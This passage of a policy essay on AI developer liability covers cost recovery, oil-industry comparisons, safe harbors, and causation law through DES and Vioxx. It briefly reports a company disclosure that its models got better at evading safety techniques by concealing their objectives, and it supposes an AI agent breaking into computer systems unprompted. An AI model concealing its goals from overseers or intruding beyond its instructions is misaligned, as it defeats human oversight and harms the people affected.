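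Dividing the bill by share of users would also weaken developers' incentive to be careful. Suppose a state attributes $30 million of its cyberattack costs to AI, and a developer with 40% of the users pays $12 million. If better safeguards on its model prevented $10 million of the damage, the bill would fall to $20 million and the developer's share to $8 million. The developer would save only $4 million, so it wouldn't install safeguards that cost $5 million, even though they would prevent twice that much harm. The state could instead charge each developer for the attacks that used its model, but then it would have to trace each attack, which a cost-recovery law is supposed to make unnecessary.

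Frazier calls it "a big assumption" that anyone can trace a meaningful fraction of attacks to AI, and he admits that his plan will work only if governments can determine each company's share fairly and accurately. He expected companies to fight Vermont's law in court for months or years, partly by arguing that it punishes them for conduct that was legal at the time. He therefore wanted legislators to see what happened in Vermont before settling the details of an AI law. The objection about past conduct would be weaker against an AI law passed before the harm occurred, because developers would know the rule when they released their models.

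He also considers the objection that only the people who misuse a model should pay. He replies that carmakers don't pay for accidents that drivers alone cause, but do pay when a defective car injures someone. He thinks a developer that can't make a model resistant to seriously harmful misuse shouldn't release it. The comparison assumes that being open to misuse is a defect, but cars aren't considered defective just because drivers can use them to run people over.

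Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, offer another defence of the argument about customers' use. They think that blaming individual users distracts people from what companies and governments could do, as criticism of the climate activist Greta Thunberg for her plastic bottles did. One of their examples is the short notice telling ChatGPT's users to check important information, which leaves users to catch the errors. They don't excuse people who misuse AI, and the argument doesn't require them to, since a user and a developer can both be responsible for the same harm.

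### Comparisons with industry campaigns

In April 2024, Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the AI research group EleutherAI, used the comparison to argue that governments should set the rules for AI. He told a conference that it isn't the responsibility of oil companies to solve climate change, and that governments should stop them from causing it, "or at least make them pay to clean it up" (Pringle, 2024, *Asking Big Tech to police AI is like turning to ‘oil companies’*). Payment is his second choice, so the comparison supports regulation before harm at least as well as it supports liability.

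In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) compare the debate about AI regulation with earlier ones about tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. In those disputes, they write, industries promoted biased research and insisted that there wasn't enough evidence to act. They invite readers to guess which of three similar-sounding quotations is about AI. One comes from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against climate action, and one from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed SB 1047.

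Similar wording is weak evidence of similar motives, however, because asking for more evidence is reasonable when there isn't much. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone limits on what developers may do with their systems. But they argue that it is a reason to move quickly on requiring developers to register models, assess risks and report incidents, because those rules would produce the missing evidence.

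Kayser-Bril (2026) notes in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that tobacco companies sowed doubt about the dangers of their products, whereas AI executives publicize the future dangers of theirs. He thinks the executives do this to distract politicians from present harms such as discrimination, and to suggest that only their companies can control the technology.

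He offers little direct evidence of this motive, and *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) gives good reasons to doubt it. Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before he worked in the technology industry. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The warnings are probably sincere, but a sincere warning can still be good advertising, as Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*.

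Some AI leaders also oppose regulation in more traditional ways. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz are among those who put $50 million into a political committee that backs supporters of lighter AI regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026). In August 2026, the campaign group Public Citizen denounced the industry for warning about cyberattacks after blocking regulation (Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* (2026)).

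Lying about a danger is more serious than lobbying against rules. Guest (2026), in *We've been here before!*, says there is good reason to think AI companies are knowingly misleading the public, as tobacco companies did. The best proof would be internal records that contradict a company's public statements, like those researchers have found at Exxon.

### What Exxon's scientists predicted

Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil’s global warming projections*, reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by the company's staff. They found 16 temperature projections dating from 1977 to 2003, 12 of them from models that Exxon's scientists had built or run. Depending on the method, 63% to 83% of the projections were accurate, meaning that any difference from the warming that followed was within the statistical uncertainty. The average projection was 0.20°C of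 warming per decade, almost the same as the 0.19°C average of 18 projections by academic and government scientists.

Exxon's scientists also predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable in 2000, give or take five years. The United Nations' climate panel announced in 1995 that it had detected a human effect. Yet in 1999 the company's chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that climate projections relied on "completely unproven" models or "sheer speculation". An internal memo from 1988 shows that this was deliberate, because it describes a public strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science.

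Two of the three researchers have given expert help in lawsuits against oil companies, but anyone can check the projections against the temperature record. The researchers' results show that Exxon knew as much as other scientists did, but not that it knew more. Five of the 12 documents containing the projections were published papers, which governments could have read. The charge that Exxon contradicted its own scientists is therefore stronger than the charge that it hid a discovery.

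According to *INDRA* (2026), a paper on a tool for searching industry archives, scholars have only tens of thousands of pages of the fossil-fuel industry's internal documents. Lawsuits may release millions more.

### What AI companies have said in public

Anthropic has publicly warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning appeared in the prospectus for its share sale, published on 26 October 2026, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The company also disclosed that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

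Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic had played down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on making AI systems do what people intend, was blunter in September, when he wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the decade and said that the company had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence (State of AI, *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us*, 2026).

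Other companies are less outspoken. The Future of Life Institute (2025) notes that the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, signed a public statement on the risk of extinction, while Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the biggest risk could be missing out. It also finds that Meta's leaders rarely discussed extreme risks. The argument from knowledge therefore applies more clearly to some developers than others.

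Even at Anthropic, "knew" overstates what people understood about the danger of extinction. Exxon's scientists understood how carbon dioxide traps heat and could calculate roughly how much warming to expect. Hubinger's figure is a considered guess about future systems, and he thought the risk from current models was low. "Knew" is more accurate for smaller dangers, since Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that attackers had already used AI to find security flaws and write malicious software.

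But a company can be to blame for harm it wasn't certain it would cause. A driver who thinks her brakes have a 10% chance of failing is careless to drive.

### Whether a public warning reduces responsibility

If the driver warns everyone about her brakes and then drives through town, passengers who get in anyway have accepted some of the risk, but pedestrians haven't. Similarly, an investor who has read Anthropic's prospectus can hardly claim to have been deceived if an AI disaster makes the shares worthless. But a patient whose hospital shuts down after an AI-assisted cyberattack never had a choice, so the warning doesn't reduce what the company owes that patient.

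Critics accuse Exxon of continuing to sell oil while misleading people who might have restricted it. An AI developer that honestly warns the public avoids the deception and gives governments a chance to act. It loses much of the credit for this if it then lobbies against the rules that its own warnings would justify.

A company that has warned of a danger also finds it harder to defend its decision to carry on, because it can no longer plead ignorance. Before Anthropic published its prospectus, State of AI predicted that a frank admission of catastrophic danger would be useful to plaintiffs' lawyers. Anthropic's best defense is that it makes AI safer by taking part in its development. Its founders told investors that they had started the company largely to help the world gain the benefits of AI and "avoid its dangers" (Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include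 possible harms from runaway AI*). This is a good defense only if Anthropic's participation makes a catastrophe less likely, even after counting any pressure it puts on rivals to hurry. Oil companies have the weaker excuse that they are meeting their customers' demand for energy.

If courts treated warnings as evidence of guilt, companies would have a reason to stop giving them. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that cautions companies against putting dangers in writing, and point to *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), which Ford lost after discussing risks in internal documents. They would require developers to document the dangers of their models, which would make silence illegal. Strict liability would also reduce the problem, but a company would then owe the same compensation whatever it knew, so supporters of the comparison with oil companies would have to rely on their other three arguments.

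## The case for limiting AI developers' liability

The threat of lawsuits can lead a developer to improve its model or to withdraw a useful one. Opponents of broad liability worry more about withdrawal. Few of them want developers to escape all responsibility. They mostly want a contract or statute to set the limits in advance, so that a company doesn't have to wait years for a jury to decide what it owes.

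### Contracts instead of lawsuits

Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that American innovation has often flourished where injury law hardly applies. His examples include COVID vaccines, SpaceX's launches and mobile phone towers, which all have some legal protection. No such law protects software, but suing over it has been hard anyway, because injury law mostly deals with physical harm and customers accept contracts in which the maker disclaims responsibility. Ball's examples are selective, since American companies also developed jet airliners and many modern medicines while facing lawsuits over them.

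Ball doubts that software's protection from liability will cover AI for long. Judges built strict product liability with little help from legislators, and they could extend it to AI in the same way. He expects any limits judges set to weaken over time, as earlier limits did. He also compares injury lawsuits to a casino, because only the luckiest claimants win large sums.

One proposal would let a developer and its business customers agree on who pays for foreseeable harm. AI systems on both sides would negotiate the terms, which would depend on the work. A florist might get a generous guarantee, while a hospital would have to bear more of the risk itself. Developers that took part would gain protection from injury lawsuits, and legislators could set minimum standards for the contracts.

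This would suit the florist, because if her AI agent orders 10,000 roses instead of 100, the contract determines who pays and nobody has to prove negligence. But the hospital's patients haven't signed a contract. A reader commented below the essay that the main dispute is over what a careless developer owes an injured third party. Ball says the contracts could provide for third parties too. However, the developer and the hospital would have little reason to be generous to a stranger who took no part in the negotiation and could no longer sue the developer, so legislators would have to set the patient's compensation.

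Ball doesn't offer contracts as an answer to catastrophes, such as a pandemic that starts with a drug company's AI research. He thinks liability alone does little to prevent these either, because managers tend not to think about such extreme losses. He considers a compromise in which developers accept a regulator like the FDA in exchange for a firm limit on their liability. Ball might therefore accept something like the prior approval that Sacks wants liability to make unnecessary. Another compromise is to protect companies that follow industry safety standards, while letting a company with a better idea ignore the standards and rely on its insurance.

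### Tools with many uses

The computer scientist Andrew Ng made a different argument when he opposed SB 1047 in 2024. He compared an AI model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that motor makers would close down or make motors too weak to be useful if they had to pay whenever somebody used a motor to do harm. Fei-Fei Li, another computer scientist, objected that no developer can predict every use of its model.

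Negligence law already partly accounts for this, because a company only has to guard against harm that it could reasonably foresee. But it can be liable even if it couldn't have foreseen the exact use. A developer that tests whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon has clearly foreseen that kind of harm. SB 1047 was also much narrower than Ng's imaginary motor law, since it concerned only catastrophic harm.

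The comparison with motors works best for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer, like a motor maker, can't see who uses its product or what they use it for. But a developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor requests, refuse some of them and close accounts.

Ng's argument is more convincing against strict liability for every use. A developer that had to pay for any poisoning its model assisted might stop the model from answering most questions about toxic chemicals. This would affect few poisoners, but many students and factory safety officers would lose a useful source of advice.

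### Benefits that developers don't keep

Developers usually keep only part of the value their models create, and that part may be very small. Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2% of the social value of their innovations, and that most of the rest went to consumers. Opponents of broad liability conclude that developers shouldn't have to pay for all the harm their models cause, since they don't receive all the benefits.

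Weil prefers subsidies, and protection from lawsuits is a poor substitute because it gives developers a larger reward when their models cause more harm. Suppose two models each bring the public $5 billion in benefits, but one causes $100 million of harm and the other $2 billion. Complete immunity would spare each developer the cost of that harm, so the second would gain twenty times as much as the first for the same public benefit. Equal subsidies would reward both developers equally and leave the second with a strong reason to make its model safer.

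Immunity is easier to enact than a subsidy, though, because the government doesn't have to spend anything. Voters might object to subsidizing some of the richest companies in the world. If Congress refused to pay a subsidy, a partial limit on liability might be better than losing a model that does more good than harm.

### Paying twice for insurance

The law professor Mark Geistfeld doubts that strict liability would always help even the people it compensates. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026), he examines strict enterprise liability, under which a business pays for injuries its product causes even if nobody can show negligence or a defect. Many scholars favor this rule for AI because it is hard to prove what went wrong inside a model. Geistfeld points out that many victims already have health insurance, so the company's liability insurance covers the same injuries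 and the public pays for both policies.

Suppose a million people use an AI medical device, which injures 100 of them a year at a cost of $100,000 each in treatment and lost wages. Their own insurance covers this $10 million. Under strict liability, the developer improves the device and prevents 20 of the injuries. It pays $8 million for the other 80 and $4 million for lawyers and administration, and raises its prices to recover the $12 million. Customers would pay $2 million more in total even if their own insurance premiums fell by the full $10 million, and $7 million more if their premiums fell by only $5 million.

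But the 20 people who escaped injury also avoided pain and disability, which health insurance can't make up for. If avoiding them was worth more than $100,000 to each person, strict liability was worth the extra $2 million. If the extra cost was $7 million, the threshold rises to $350,000. Geistfeld's argument is therefore strongest for minor injuries and much weaker if strict liability prevents deaths, since the US Department of Transportation values preventing a single death at more than $13 million.

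It also works better for customers than for bystanders. A cyclist hit by somebody else's self-driving car receives compensation without having paid a higher price for the car.

### Logue's conditions for enterprise liability

Kyle Logue, another law professor, also considers health insurance but draws a different lesson from it. Health insurers don't charge people more for using dangerous AI products, so customers have little financial reason to choose safe ones. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (2026), he argues that enterprise liability is justified if three conditions hold:

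1. Of those whom the threat of paying would influence, the business can reduce the risk most cheaply.
2. Customers don't respond to the risk, because they misjudge it and their own insurance hides its cost.
3. The remaining accidents are separate enough for an insurer to spread their cost.

A self-driving car that fails to see a lorry and injures its owner normally meets all three. The manufacturer can correct the software in every car, while the owner can do very little. Her health insurer would have charged her the same whichever car she had bought. And crashes on different roads are mostly independent. If a million cars each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of such a crash every year, an insurer can expect about 100 crashes a year, and between 80 and 120 in about 19 years out of 20. A faulty update that made thousands of cars crash on the same day would be much harder to insure.

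For physical injuries, Logue proposes a federal scheme modelled on workers' compensation. An agency would pay victims fixed benefits regardless of who was at fault, and victims would lose the right to sue under state law. The scheme could reduce the legal costs that Geistfeld discusses. It would also limit what developers owe, although they would pay far more often than under negligence law.

Financial advice, by contrast, fails the third condition, because an insurer can't spread a loss that hits all its customers together. Suppose an AI adviser puts a retiree's $200,000 into a broad share fund and the market falls by 30%. The developer can reduce bad advice, but it can't prevent a market crash. If a million clients had made the same investment, they would each lose $60,000 at the same time, or $60 billion in total.

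Logue would still hold the developer responsible for negligent advice, for example if the retiree had said she needed the money next month. He would also make it strictly liable for carrying out an instruction wrongly, such as buying the wrong fund. But the developer wouldn't have to guarantee that her investments made money.

A catastrophe caused by AI would involve physical injury, but like the market crash, it would harm many people at once, so Logue's reasons for enterprise liability don't extend to it. Weil's argument for strict liability in such cases depends on strict liability making developers more careful, whether or not insurers can cover the loss.

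### Two existing shields

The best-known American liability shield, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, protects online platforms. In 1995, a New York court had held the online service Prodigy responsible for a user's defamatory message, partly because Prodigy screened posts. A service that did no screening would have been safer from liability. Congress reversed this with Section 230. A platform no longer counts as the publisher of what others post, and it can remove offensive material in good faith without becoming liable.

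Congress hoped that platforms would moderate more if doing so didn't expose them to lawsuits, but it didn't require them to moderate. Federal courts soon decided that platforms were protected even if they left a defamatory post up after learning about it. The victim could still sue the person who wrote the post, if that person could be identified.

Section 230 doesn't protect a company from liability for material it helped to create, so it probably doesn't cover much of what an AI model writes. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who sponsored the law, have said that it doesn't protect generative AI. In *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argue that giving all AI a similar immunity would usually be unworkable. They would apply different rules to different uses and harms, including negligence for some and strict liability for others.

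The second shield protects gun makers. From the late 1990s, more than 30 American cities and counties sued the gun industry over the costs of shootings. The industry's supporters feared that legal bills alone could ruin it and that companies would have to pay for other people's crimes. In 2005, Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which blocks most lawsuits against makers and dealers over the criminal misuse of guns. The law still allows some suits, such as when a dealer supplies a gun to someone it should know is likely to misuse it, or when a company causes the harm by knowingly breaking a law on gun sales.

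The gun industry gave up little in return. The same act requires dealers to supply a lock or another safety device with most handguns they sell, but it doesn't require anyone to approve a gun's design, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission has no authority over guns. Makers of childhood vaccines, by contrast, need FDA approval, and a compensation fund pays people injured by their vaccines.

The gun law is a reasonable model for AI only if a human criminal is to blame. When an AI agent breaks into a computer system without being told to, the victim may have no criminal to sue.

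### Safe harbors for AI

A safe harbor protects a company from liability if the company meets certain conditions. In June 2025, U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed one in the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act. It would protect a developer when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the developer's AI to serve a client and the AI makes an error.

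In exchange, the developer would have to publish how it trained and tested the product, along with the instructions that shape the product's behavior. It would also have to warn professionals about the product's known failures. It would have 30 days to update these documents after discovering a serious new kind of failure. The protection would cover ordinary negligence but not recklessness or wilful misconduct.

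The information would help a careful doctor decide when to trust the product. But if an AI system missed a tumour because its developer was careless, and the doctor reasonably relied on the result, the patient couldn't recover damages from the developer and probably couldn't prove malpractice against the doctor. The RISE Act hadn't moved past introduction by August 2026, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

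SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's proposed *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would shield developers from much larger claims. It would cover harm that kills or seriously injures at least 100 people or does at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm would have to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI model acting by itself in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill would protect a developer that had published a safety plan and a report on its tests, had followed the plan before release, and hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

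Under the bill, a developer that met these conditions but was careless in some other way could owe damages if its model helped terrorists kill 90 people, but nothing if they killed 100. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill would make developers strictly liable once harm reaches a similar threshold.

OpenAI supported SB 3444 in April 2026, saying that the bill's approach would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* that Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Weil told Munis that it offered near-total protection in exchange for very weak requirements.

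In May, OpenAI told Illinois senators that it didn't support the safe harbor and had backed the bill for its other provisions, according to testimony quoted in Miller (2026), *It's just a bill*. Both companies endorsed a different bill, SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July. The law makes Illinois the first state to require outside audits of large frontier developers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

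California considered using private certification, much like Ball's compromise based on industry standards. An early version of SB 813 would have given developers civil immunity for harm from an AI model that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). The state's attorney general would have chosen the certifying bodies. But if developers could choose among them, the bodies might compete for business by being lenient. Legislators later rewrote the bill around AI auditors designated by a state agency, and it became law in September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

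Congress could also limit liability through preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the Senate proposal for a duty of care would override state AI laws. The effect on victims would depend on the wording. If the bill overrode only laws written specifically for AI, victims could still sue for negligence under ordinary state law. If it overrode negligence claims too, they would need a federal right to compensation instead.

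## Whether harm shown only by statistics can be charged to a producer

Even strict liability requires a victim to prove that the defendant's product caused the injury. The victim may be unable to do so if nobody knows which company made the product, or if the harm shows only as a higher rate of illness among users. Several American courts have changed their rules to help victims who can't identify the manufacturer, but they have done much less for people who can't show that the product made them ill.

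### DES and the unknown manufacturer

Diethylstilbestrol, or DES, is a synthetic hormone that British researchers invented in 1937 and never patented. From 1947, the FDA let American companies sell it to prevent miscarriages. A trial at the University of Chicago found in 1953 that it didn't work, but doctors went on prescribing it, and between 1.5 million and 3 million pregnant women took it. In 1971, doctors in Boston reported on eight young women with a vaginal cancer that was almost unknown at their age. Seven of their mothers had taken DES during pregnancy, while none of the 32 mothers in a comparison group had. Later that year, the FDA banned the use of DES to prevent miscarriages.

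Later research estimated that the daughters' risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma, the main type of this cancer, was about 40 times the normal level. Lawyers use the term "signature disease" for an illness that rarely has any cause other than one particular substance. A daughter with this cancer could prove fairly easily that DES was responsible, but she could not easily prove which company had made the DES her mother took. All the companies used the same formula, and pharmacists dispensed whatever brand they had. The cancer took at least ten years to appear, and by then the records were often gone.

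Judith Sindell sued 11 drug companies in California, and a trial court dismissed her case because she couldn't say which of them had made the DES her mother took. Her lawyers pointed to a 1948 case in which two hunters had carelessly fired towards a third man and one of them had hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose shot it was, so the judges held both hunters liable unless one could prove the shot wasn't his. But about 200 companies had made DES, and only five were involved in Sindell's appeal, so the company responsible might not have been among them.

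In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), four of the seven judges on the Supreme Court of California created market-share liability. A daughter harmed by the drug DES had to sue companies that together sold a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken. Each company would then pay the same share of her damages as it had of the market, unless it could prove that it hadn't made the pills her mother took. One company had already escaped liability by showing that it didn't make DES until after Sindell was born. The judges reasoned that negligent companies should bear the loss rather than an innocent victim, and that making them pay would encourage safer products.

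Over many cases, market-share liability charges each company for roughly the harm it caused. Suppose DES injured 1,000 women, each with damages of $1 million, and one company sold 10% of the pills. Its pills probably injured about 100 of the women, which is $100 million of harm. The company pays $100,000 in each of the 1,000 cases, which also comes to $100 million.

The three dissenting judges objected that a company might have to pay even though it almost certainly had nothing to do with the claimant's injury. That is true in any single case, since a company with 10% of the market has a 90% chance of not having caused the injury. The majority's answer depends on many women suing and on courts knowing the market shares, which took years of further litigation to establish in California. Under the rule, Sindell also still had to prove that DES had made her ill, which might have been difficult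 because her cancer was a bladder tumour, not the disease characteristic of DES exposure.

Nine years later, New York had nearly 500 DES cases. In *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1989), the New York Court of Appeals divided damages by each company's share of the national market. It went further than California by holding a company liable even if it could prove that it hadn't made the pills in question. The court thought a company would get a windfall if it avoided paying because its pill looked distinctive. In its view, a company's liability came from the risk it had created for the whole public by selling DES for use in pregnancy, rather than from injuring a particular woman.

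By then, courts in Wisconsin and Washington had adopted rules of their own, while those in Missouri and Iowa had refused to help women who couldn't identify the manufacturer.

| State | How the court divides damages | Can a company escape by proving that it didn't make the pills? |
|---|---|---|
| California | By share of the market | Yes |
| New York | By share of the national market | No |
| Wisconsin | By how much risk each company created for the claimant, with market share as one factor | Yes |
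| Washington | Equally at first, but a company that proves it had a smaller share pays less and the others make up the difference | Yes |

If a woman in Washington sues three companies and one proves that it had only 10% of the market, that company pays 10% of her damages and the other two pay 45% each. In California and New York, each company pays only its own market share, so a woman who sues companies that together had 70% of the market recovers 70% of her damages.

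Under New York's rule, a company with a distinctive pill can pay for more harm than it caused. Suppose half of the 1,000 mothers remember what their pills looked like. Of the 100 women whom the company injured, 50 can identify it and recover their full damages from it, a total of $50 million. In California, it also pays 10% in the 500 cases in which the mother doesn't remember, for a total of $100 million, which equals the harm it caused. In New York, it pays 10% in all the other 950 cases, for a total of $145 million. The distinctive pill also helps the company's own victims to find it, so it isn't simply a windfall for the company.

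Market-share liability suited DES because every company sold the same chemical, so each company's share of sales roughly matched its share of the harm. Courts have mostly refused to apply it to asbestos because some asbestos products release far more fibres than others. AI models differ from one another at least as much as asbestos products do.

### Why courts ask for a doubling of risk

When the manufacturer is known but the illness is common, market shares don't help. The claimant has to show that the product probably caused her illness. *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Felicia Garza, et al* (Supreme Court of Texas, 2011) repeats an example from an earlier case. Suppose 6 in every 1,000 people develop an illness without taking a drug, and 9 in every 1,000 people who take it do. The drug accounts for three of the nine cases, so the chance that it caused any one of them is a third. It becomes the more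 likely cause only if more than 12 in every 1,000 users fall ill.

The relative risk, RR, is the rate of illness among users divided by the rate among similar people who don't use the product. If non-users fall ill at a rate r, users fall ill at a rate RR × r, and the extra cases are RR × r − r. The share of users' cases that the product caused is therefore

(RR × r − r) / (RR × r) = (RR − 1) / RR.

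The probability of causation is the chance that an exposure caused a particular patient's disease. Epidemiologists calculate it from the relative risk (RR) as (RR − 1)/RR. It is 9% if RR is 1.1, 67% if RR is 3, and 97.5% for the DES daughters' signature cancer, which has an RR of about 40. When RR is above 2, the probability is above 50%, which meets the usual standard of proof. Many courts therefore came to ask for evidence that the product more than doubled the risk.

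Texas applies this test unusually strictly. A claimant there needs at least two well-designed studies showing a statistically significant doubling of the risk in people whose dose and length of use were similar to hers. She must also rule out other plausible causes of her illness. Judges elsewhere have suggested that a smaller increase might be enough if the claimant has other evidence.

American courts still require proof about the individual. In 2025, a federal appeals court rejected claims by two men who fell ill after helping to clean up the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, according to Faegre Drinker's *Significant Drug & Device Developments of 2025* (2025). One man lacked good evidence that the chemicals could cause his prostate cancer (general causation), and the other that they had caused his sinus disease (specific causation).

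The doubling test makes a company's liability depend heavily on a small difference in risk. Suppose 100 users of a product would fall ill anyway, and each person who falls ill has damages of $1 million. If the relative risk is 1.9, 190 users fall ill and the company pays nothing, although its product caused 90 of the cases. If the relative risk is 2.1, 210 users fall ill and the company pays $210 million, although its product caused only 110 of the cases.

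### Vioxx

Vioxx was a painkiller that Merck designed to be easier on the stomach than older drugs. The FDA approved it in 1999. Some of Merck's employees had been worried about its effect on the heart since at least 1997. In a trial called VIGOR, patients who took Vioxx had five times as many heart attacks as those who took naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that chance and a protective effect of naproxen might explain the difference.

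A later trial, APPROVe, compared Vioxx with a placebo, so naproxen could not explain the result. It was designed to test whether Vioxx prevented bowel growths. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005), in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*, reported that 46 of the 1,287 patients on Vioxx suffered a heart attack, stroke or other clotting event, compared with 26 of the 1,299 on the placebo. After adjusting for length of follow-up, they calculated a relative risk of 1.92. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004.

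Putting 1.92 into the formula gives 0.92 / 1.92, or 48%. On this evidence alone, a typical patient who had a heart attack while taking Vioxx would narrowly fail to show that the drug was the more likely cause. But the percentage varies greatly depending on which events in the trial one counts.

| Events in APPROVe | Relative risk | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|
| All confirmed clotting events | 1.92 | 48% |
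| Clotting events in the first 18 months | 1.18 | 15% |
| Clotting events after 18 months | 4.45 | 78% |
| Heart events only | 2.80 | 64% |
| Heart attacks, strokes, and deaths from cardiovascular disease, bleeding or unknown causes | 2.06 | 51% |

Chance adds to the uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for the main result runs from 1.19 to 3.11, which corresponds to a probability of causation between 16% and 68%. The trial's result is too imprecise to justify a court rejecting a claim at 48% and accepting one at 51%.

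Merck used the difference between the first and second 18 months against claimants who had taken the drug for a shorter time, but that difference later looked much less certain. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), the trial's final analysis, also counted events after patients had stopped taking the drug. It found 59 heart attacks, strokes and deaths in the Vioxx group and 34 in the placebo group, a relative risk of 1.79, and no substantial change in that risk over time.

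Juries disagreed about Merck's liability for Vioxx. In August 2005, a Texas jury awarded $253 million to the widow of a man who had taken the drug for about eight months. A state limit on punitive damages would have cut the award to about $26 million, and in 2008 an appeals court overturned it entirely for lack of evidence that a blood clot had killed the man. Merck won most of the later trials.

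A Texas jury awarded $32 million to the family of Leonel Garza, a 71-year-old with a long history of heart disease who died after taking Merck's drug Vioxx for 25 days. Merck's lawyer told the Supreme Court of Texas that even a clinical trial shows only an increase in risk, and the judges agreed that clinical trials, like observational studies, had to show at least a doubling of risk. They dismissed the VIGOR trial because its patients had taken twice Garza's dose for a median of nine months, and the APPROVe trial partly because its relative risk was only 1.92. A third trial showed a relative risk above 3, but the court held that one study wasn't enough, and the family received nothing.

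The decision was reasonable about specific causation, since nobody had studied 25 days of use closely enough to know its effect. But the judges said that general causation required a doubling of risk, which makes little sense. An increase from 26 events to 46 in a randomised trial is strong evidence that Vioxx can cause heart attacks and strokes, even though it leaves the cause of any one patient's heart attack in doubt.

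In November 2007, Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the remaining claims, without admitting fault. Claimants had to show that they had taken enough Vioxx shortly before a heart attack or stroke, which excluded the Garzas. Payments were higher for people who had taken it longer and lower for those with other risk factors, such as smoking. The settlement therefore paid people roughly according to how likely it was that the drug had harmed them, which no jury had been allowed to do.

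### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only the extra cases, so it can miss people whom a product made ill sooner. Suppose that over ten years, 20 in every 1,000 users of a drug have a heart attack, compared with 10 in every 1,000 non-users. The formula gives a 50% probability that the drug caused a given user's heart attack. But the 10 users who would have had a heart attack anyway may have had it several years earlier because of the drug, in which case the drug contributed to all 20. The epidemiologist Sander Greenland made this criticism in *Relation of Probability of Causation to Relative Risk and Doubling Dose* (1999), and argued that courts were wrong to treat a doubling of risk as the point at which causation becomes more likely than not.

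A relative risk is also an average over different people. In APPROVe, it was 9.59 for patients who already had symptoms of clogged arteries and 1.58 for the others, which would mean probabilities of 90% and 37% that the drug caused the harm. So few patients had these symptoms that the difference could easily be due to chance. Still, Garza had severe heart disease, and his family complained that Merck had largely kept people like him out of its trials. If the drug was unusually dangerous for such patients, the average understated the probability that it killed him.

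Information about a claimant's other risks can also change the answer. In the Texas court's example, six of the nine cases have other causes. If doctors could rule out the causes of four of those six for a particular patient, three of the remaining five cases would be due to the drug, and the probability that the drug caused the patient's case would rise from 33% to 60%. A strict doubling test would prevent a jury from hearing this argument, because the relative risk in the study is still 1.5.

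Other flaws can make the formula overstate a company's responsibility. People who take a painkiller may be less healthy than those who don't, and a study that doesn't account for this will wrongly attribute some of their illnesses to the drug. Randomised trials largely avoid this problem.

### Agent Orange and Bendectin

Like regulators, courts can err by demanding too much proof or too little. Lawsuits in the 1980s over a herbicide and a medicine for morning sickness show why people worry about each error.

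American forces sprayed Agent Orange over Vietnam in the 1960s to kill the vegetation that hid enemy troops. The herbicide contained dioxin, a highly toxic impurity, and many veterans blamed it for their cancers and their children's birth defects. They had difficulty proving which company's herbicide they had been exposed to, because the military had mixed different companies' products together, and that it had caused the illnesses, which also occurred in people who had never been to Vietnam.

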